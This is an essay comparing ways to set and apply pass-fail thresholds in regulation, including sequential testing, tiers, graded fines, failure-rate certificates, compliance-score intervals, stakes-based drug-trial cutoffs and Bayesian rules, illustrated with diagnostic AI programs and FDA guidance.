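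A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 600 scans. The sequential test needs about 310 on average for a program at 92% and 280 for one at 88%, because it can stop early when the results are clear. It also lets officials validly check the results and continue testing, which an ordinary test does not. If an official recalculates a 95% confidence interval after each of ten equal batches, and the true rate is exactly at the cutoff, there is about a 19% chance that at least one interval will exclude the cutoff.

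Medical device trials already use this idea. FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) permits makers to stop a trial early for success or futility if they planned the interim checks in advance. It gives the example of a new device that is allowed a success rate up to 10 percentage points lower than an existing device's. If both succeed in 60% of patients, the trial needs about 300 patients per group. If the new device succeeds in 65%, about 130 per group are enough, but the maker doesn't know the true rate before the trial.

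The third verdict, "keep testing", doesn't settle what to do with a program whose true rate is close to 90%. Such a program needs about 480 scans on average, some runs take far longer, and its chance of passing is still about one half. The official therefore needs to set a maximum number of scans and a rule for programs still undecided at that point. While testing continues, the program is either on the market or off it, and somebody bears the risk in both cases. A maker could also withdraw a program during a bad run and resubmit it under a new name, which restarts the ratio at 1 unless the official carries over the earlier results.

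### Tiers

A tiered rule replaces one large jump with several smaller ones. A regulator might refuse programs that score below 85 out of 100, allow those from 85 to 89 only as a second opinion, allow those from 90 to 94 with regular checks, and let those at 95 or above work alone.

Adding cutoffs leads to more mistakes. Under the single cutoff, a program with a true rate of 92% gets the right verdict 82% of the time. Under the four tiers, it is placed in the correct tier only 64% of the time, and is about equally likely to be placed too high or too low. But nearly all of these mistakes are off by one tier, and the program has less than a 1% chance of being refused. Tiers are an improvement if a one-tier mistake does much less harm than a wrong refusal, which depends on whether the regulator divides the old consequence among the tiers or adds new ones.

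Tiers spread gaming across several cutoffs but don't end it. The gas guzzler tax has many steps, and carmakers still clustered on the favourable side of them. Smaller steps weaken the incentive, though. If full approval is worth $9 million to a maker and manipulating the test costs $2 million, the maker profits from cheating at a single cutoff but not at any one of nine steps worth $1 million each. However, more makers will be near a step.

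The EU's AI Act also has tiers, from prohibited uses down to minimal risk, but these sort systems mostly by what people use them for. An accurate hiring program and an inaccurate one are both high-risk, so the official still has to decide how accurate a high-risk system must be. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers's criticism that the categories are predefined and rigid and that providers largely certify themselves.

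### Consequences that rise gradually

With enough tiers, a rule becomes a sliding scale. The legal scholar Adam Kolber set out the general idea in his 2014 article *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he explains that a legal relationship is smooth if a gradual change in the input causes a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. He accepts that criminal law must draw difficult lines but argues that crossing one need not have a dramatic effect. Somebody who has barely committed a crime could receive a punishment that reflects how blameworthy or dangerous they are.

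Suppose a regulator fines the maker of any diagnostic program that scores below 90 out of 100. A flat fine might be $500,000. A graded one might be

fine = $100,000 × (90 − score), if the score is below 90

An unlucky maker with a score of 89 pays $500,000 under the first rule and $100,000 under the second. The second rule, like a fuel-economy tax that rises smoothly, gives makers no special reason to concentrate on the last point before the line.

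The graded fine still penalizes makers for bad luck without rewarding them for good luck. A program with a true rate of exactly 90% will score below 90 about 42% of the time, so its maker would pay an average of about $210,000 under the flat fine and about $120,000 under the graded one. Starting the fine at a score of 85 would spare most of these makers, but would also reduce the fine for bad programs.

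A more serious objection is that a graded fine requires more measurement. Under the flat fine, an inspector who sees a score of 75 out of 100 can stop, because the true rate is almost certainly below 90%. Under the graded fine, that score leaves the right amount uncertain by about $850,000 in either direction, and narrowing this to $100,000 would take about 7,200 scans. The graded fine requires precise measurement for every maker who owes anything, rather than only for those near the cutoff, and each of these makers has a reason to argue for a higher score.

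Predictability is also a concern. In *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, Eisenberg lists it among the values of the law, alongside fairness and proportionality, but observes that the law is full of situations where a tiny change in conduct drastically changes the punishment. A published formula is as predictable as a published cutoff if the input is easy to measure. When the input is something like blameworthiness, the decision-maker has much more discretion, and two similar offenders may receive different sentences for no reason either can identify.

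Some consequences are also hard to apply by degrees. A company can't half publish a model's weights, and a surgeon can't half implant a valve. A regulator can sometimes find a partial version, such as allowing a program in ten hospitals before allowing it in a hundred. In other cases the harm rises sharply at a threshold, so a sharp change in legal requirements is appropriate. If a model becomes dangerous only when it can help with the last missing step in making a weapon, a safeguard that grows in proportion to the model's test score would be too strict before that point and too weak after it.

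Kolber (2020), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, concedes that some law is hard to smooth but thinks the exercise is still useful. He complains that scholars argue about how to classify conduct without making clear what should follow from the classification. It is easy to make the same mistake when setting a numerical threshold. Experts asked to choose a minimum accuracy for diagnostic programs can't answer sensibly until they know whether failing means a fine, a warning label or a ban.

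### Certificates with a stated failure rate

Levy and Perl want regulators to decide openly how often a system may fail and then have statisticians check whether it stays within that limit. They take the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. They argue that AI laws require evidence of safety but specify neither an acceptable failure rate nor a technical way to verify one.

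In the first stage of Levy and Perl's procedure, a public authority sets the maximum failure probability and the operating domain, which is the range of variations the system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera or typing errors in a question. Levy and Perl insist that engineers cannot derive the maximum failure probability from the technology. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will accept in return for faster travel.

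In the second stage, a tester estimates the failure rate without seeing inside the system. For a single picture, the software makes many slightly altered copies and records the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the tester can calculate how often a wrong answer will cross a chosen confidence level:

P(failure) = 1 − Φ((level − average score) / standard deviation)

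where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. If the wrong answers have an average confidence of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a level of 0.50 is six standard deviations away, and the formula gives a failure rate of one in a billion. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. For 99% confidence, the margin is

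√(ln(100) / (2 × number of pictures))

The system receives a certificate only if the average plus the margin is no higher than the authority's maximum.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. The authority divides the permitted risk among three problems: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in an ageing sensor. It weights each by how often it occurs. Suppose the total may not exceed 0.10%. If the system fails 0.4% of the time in glare, which is present 10% of the time, 1% of the time with scratches, which are present 2% of the time, and 0.03% of the time from noise, which is always present, the total is

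0.10 × 0.4% + 0.02 × 1% + 1 × 0.03% = 0.09%

and the system is within its budget. In a sunnier place with glare 15% of the time, the total would be 0.11% and the same system would fail.

The demonstration describes the steps but reports no measured failure rates, and its target, the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours, is out of reach. Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample in advance, but they don't give the result. Reducing the margin to one in a billion would take about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures, even if the system never fails. Testing a million pictures a second, that would take about 73,000 years. With 10,000 pictures, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, which might be good enough for a program that sorts job applications but not for one that controls brakes.

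The normal distribution lets the tester estimate, for each picture, the rate of failures much rarer than any in the sample. The tester checks whether the scores look normal and, if they don't, tries a mathematical transformation to make them so. The weakness of this method is that checking a thousand scores provides little evidence about what happens once in a billion.

For some language-model tests, even this check fails. When researchers replaced random characters in sentences to imitate typing errors, the scores often weren't normally distributed before or after the transformation, so the formal guarantee didn't apply. The estimates were still close to exhaustive counts. In two cases, the method estimated that the model handled 94.44% and 93.94% of altered sentences correctly, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. This is good evidence that the method is accurate for failure rates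 around 6%, but not for very rare failures.

Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the operating domain until the scores are normally distributed, for instance by testing substitutions of similar words instead of typing errors. The certificate would have to state what it leaves out. But a developer who narrows the domain after a failed check is changing the question to one the method can answer, and people will still make typing errors that the certificate doesn't cover.

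The method also tests only pictures that the system classifies correctly before anyone alters them. A braking system that misses one pedestrian in 20 on a clear day could therefore get an excellent result, unless the authority sets a separate requirement for ordinary accuracy. Because the alterations are random, the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attempts to find an alteration that makes the system fail.

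The procedure uses probabilities but still ends in a pass or a fail. The maximum failure probability is a cutoff, and the whole margin must fit below it, so uncertainty counts against the developer, as it does under the lower-limit rule. The procedure's main contribution is to require the authority to publish the cutoff, the domain and the decision rule before testing begins, and to let a challenger repeat the test.

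### Compliance scores with an "undecided" zone

A certificate can also allow a third result besides pass and fail. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, calculate a 95% interval for a score that combines a model's accuracy, its robustness to altered inputs, and a measure of how much its predictions depend on particular pieces of information. A system passes if the whole interval is above the cutoff, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is undecided otherwise.

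In one example, two models check a simulated AI agent, one before it acts and one afterwards. The combined score is 0.808, with an interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The agent may go ahead if the cutoff is 0.75. With a cutoff of 0.80, which falls inside the interval, a person reviews the decision even though the score is higher. The certificate expires after 90 days because the system and its surroundings can change.

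The interval has to account for the parts of the score coming from the same test cases. An unusually easy set of cases can raise all the parts together, so their errors don't cancel out. In another example, Sokolov and colleagues multiply the scores of two credit models to get 0.827. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval from 0.796 to 0.857, but the correct interval is 0.787 to 0.867. With a cutoff of 0.79, a system would pass under the first calculation but be undecided under the second.

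Their results also show that the score depends on how its three parts are averaged, a larger problem that the intervals don't cover. For one credit model, the ordinary average gives 0.631, the geometric mean 0.535, the root mean square 0.699, and a method based on distance from an ideal score 0.380. None of the intervals is wider than 0.075. With a cutoff of 0.60, the model therefore passes clearly under two methods and fails clearly under the other two. If a regulator sets a cutoff for such a score without specifying the averaging method, whoever calculates the score can determine the verdict by choosing the method.

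### Cutoffs that depend on the stakes

All the procedures so far could use the same cutoff for every product. The formula for weighing mistakes suggests that the cutoff should vary with the harm each mistake would do. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat applied this idea to drug trials in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019). The usual cutoff in these trials allows a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug. They calculated that this chance should be between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

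Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the paper, set out the method. They estimated the severity of each disease from American health statistics for 2010:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of people with the disease)

Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same formula gave 0.07 for the harmful effects of medical treatment, which they used as the harm per patient of approving a drug that doesn't work. They then looked for the trial size and cutoff that would minimise total expected harm, including harm to patients who receive a useless drug during the trial and to patients who wait longer for a good drug because the trial is large.

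The analysis assumes that a drug has an even chance of working before the trial. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so the regulator should approve unless the drug is more than about 91% likely to be useless. A dying patient with no alternative may reasonably accept a drug with only a 9% chance of working.

The 1.2% cutoff for prostate cancer is less strict than it appears. On the 2015 figures, a prostate cancer drug that just clears it is a little under 60% likely to work, compared with about 75% for a drug that just clears 2.5% in a conventional trial with 90% power. The false-approval rate is low because the best trial under the model is very large, with about 2,400 patients in each group instead of about 1,350, which makes both false approvals and false rejections rarer. Comparing 1.2% with 2.5% therefore shows only that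 a larger trial with a stricter cutoff would do less harm under the model's assumptions, not that the FDA demands too little evidence for prostate cancer drugs.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions that every drug has the same harmful effects and that each drug either works by a fixed amount or doesn't work at all. The severity figures also cover whole diseases, although doctors now divide some, such as breast cancer, into subtypes with very different outlooks. A drug for a deadly subtype would face the stricter cutoff suited to the disease's lower average severity.

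A lenient cutoff also attracts companies with poor drugs, as in Bates and colleagues' example of the $10 million trial. At a false-approval rate of 2.5%, testing a useless drug pays only if approval is worth more than $400 million, but at 27.8%, $36 million is enough. The assumption that a drug has an even chance of working would then be too optimistic, and the regulator would have to tighten the cutoff again.

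The FDA already adjusts its standards to patients' needs without a formula. UCLA Anderson Review describes this as a "broad, potentially unfair power" that nevertheless extends lives, because patients who have run out of options can try riskier drugs. A published table of cutoffs by disease would make the FDA's decisions more predictable. It would also give patient groups and companies specific numbers to lobby over, and a disease's cutoff would have to change whenever a better treatment arrived.

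### The probability that a treatment works

Unlike a p-value, a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a treatment works, based on the data and earlier knowledge. A prior distribution represents the earlier knowledge by assigning a probability to each possible success rate. After the trial, Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give a posterior distribution. In an example from the FDA's 2010 device guidance, the prior gives a 38% chance that more than 40% of patients will suffer a serious complication. After one complication in ten patients, that chance falls to about 4%.

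Under the guidance, a maker can demonstrate a claim by showing that the claim's posterior probability is high enough. The FDA mentions 90%, 95% and 99% as possible levels, and requires more certainty when a device could kill or disable someone.

The diagnostic program's result depends heavily on the prior. If the official starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, a score of 92 out of 100 gives a 69% probability that the true rate is above 90%, which is too low for a 95% requirement. Suppose an earlier version got 190 out of 200 scans right. If the official gives those scans the same weight as the new ones, the probability rises to about 99% and the program passes. If each old scan gets half the weight of a new one, the probability is 94.6% and the program narrowly fails. The cutoff now applies to the probability instead of the score, and the official's most important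 decision is how similar the two versions are.

The FDA's guidance limits how much a prior can help a device pass. At full weight, the earlier version's record alone would give the new program a 99% chance of exceeding 90% accuracy, so the program would have met the requirement before anyone tested it. The FDA recommends that a claim's probability before the trial be lower than the level required for success, and warns against borrowing more patients from old studies than the new one enrols. Makers should include both favourable and unfavourable studies, agree on the prior with the agency beforehand, and not switch to or from a Bayesian analysis after the trial has begun. They should also report the ordinary false-pass rate, which is how often their plan would approve a bad device.

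FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft that the agency issued in January, extends the approach to drugs. A trial typically succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The draft describes three ways to choose a and c. A company can set them so that a useless drug passes no more than 2.5% of the time, which keeps the usual standard. It can interpret the probability directly, so that c = 0.98 means accepting a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work. Or it can take account of the disease's seriousness, the other treatments available and the harm from each kind of mistake, and choose the values that minimise expected loss. The third way would allow a calculation like Isakov and colleagues'.

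Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent bowel infections that the FDA approved in 2022, has already benefited from this approach. Its main trial formally included results from an earlier, smaller one. Borrowing results in this way is most useful for children and people with rare diseases, because a conventional trial may need more patients than doctors can find.

The draft also measures mistakes differently, counting false positives among the drugs that passed, as OIML's specific consumer's risk does. But the success criterion still needs a value for c, and a company whose drug reaches 97.9% when c is 98% will feel much as it would with a p-value just above the limit.

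### How the options compare

| Option | Accuracy | Predictability | Cost | Room for gaming | Ease of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | Mistakes mostly near the line | High if the decision rule is public | Low | High just below the line | Easy, by repeating the measurement |
| Sequential test | Same error rates from fewer tests | Boundaries known, length unknown | Low on average | Restarting after a bad run | Fairly easy if every result is on record |
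| Tiers | More mistakes, each smaller | High | Low to moderate | Spread over several edges | Easy, but more cases to hear |
| Graded consequences | Small errors have small effects | High only if the input is easy to measure | High | No special reward at the line | Many disputes over small amounts |
| Failure-rate certificate | Good if its assumptions hold | High once the authority sets the maximum | Very high for rare failures | Choice of operating domain | Fairly easy, by repeating the test |
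| Stakes-based cutoff | Better if the cost estimates are right | High if published for each disease | Moderate | Lobbying over severity | Hard, since costs are matters of judgment |
| Bayesian rule | Better if the earlier evidence is relevant | Depends on agreeing the prior early | Smaller trials, more analysis | Choice of earlier studies | Hard without a statistician |

These ratings assume that the regulator applies each option competently. An agency with two statisticians may do better with a crude cutoff it understands than with a Bayesian rule that only the applicants' consultants can check.

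### The case for a bright line

Defenders of a single line can accept nearly every criticism of it and still prefer it. They can argue that its most common mistakes do the public the least harm, even if they give some makers a real grievance. With 1,000 scans and a pass mark of 90%, a program at 89.9% will pass almost half the time, but it will harm hardly more patients than one at 90.1%. A program at 88% would do noticeably more harm, but it will pass only about 3% of the time.

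A line also limits officials' discretion. Graded penalties, severity weights and priors give the regulator more to decide, and companies with good lawyers will win more of those decisions. A small firm that scores 91 against a published pass mark of 90 can demand approval without knowing anyone at the agency, and if the agency refuses, a court can see the mistake at once.

A fixed line is also harder to weaken gradually. Moving a pass mark from 90% to 88% is a public change that opponents can fight. Giving slightly more weight to an old study, or slightly less to a rare side effect, may have the same result without anybody noticing. Anthropic's replacement of fixed tests with risk reports raised a similar worry about gradual weakening. A single number also lets customers, competitors and journalists check whether a company has kept its promise, which is valuable when the regulator is weak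 or doesn't exist.

Finally, someone usually has to make a yes-or-no decision. A hospital either buys the program or doesn't. The sequential test has two boundaries, the certificate has a maximum failure rate, and the Bayesian rule has a required probability. Defenders of a single line can reasonably ask why a regulator should pay for a more elaborate procedure that ends in another cutoff, especially since, as Kaplow argued, a simple rule costs little to apply to many similar cases.

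Whether a single line works depends on what happens to those who fall just short and on how good the measurement is. A bright line works well for lead in toys, because laboratories can measure lead accurately and a manufacturer that fails can change the paint. It works badly when narrowly failing means ruin or prison, or when the number is a poor proxy. If the proxy is poor, the line can't be defended on the grounds that mistakes near it are harmless, since a program that scores 91 on the test scans may be much worse in an ordinary clinic than one that scores 89.

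A regulator can also keep a single line but change how it tests against that line and what happens when the result is unclear. For the diagnostic program, it could keep 90% as the published requirement, test sequentially between 88% and 92% up to a limit of 1,000 scans, and allow the program to be used only alongside a radiologist if the result is still inconclusive.
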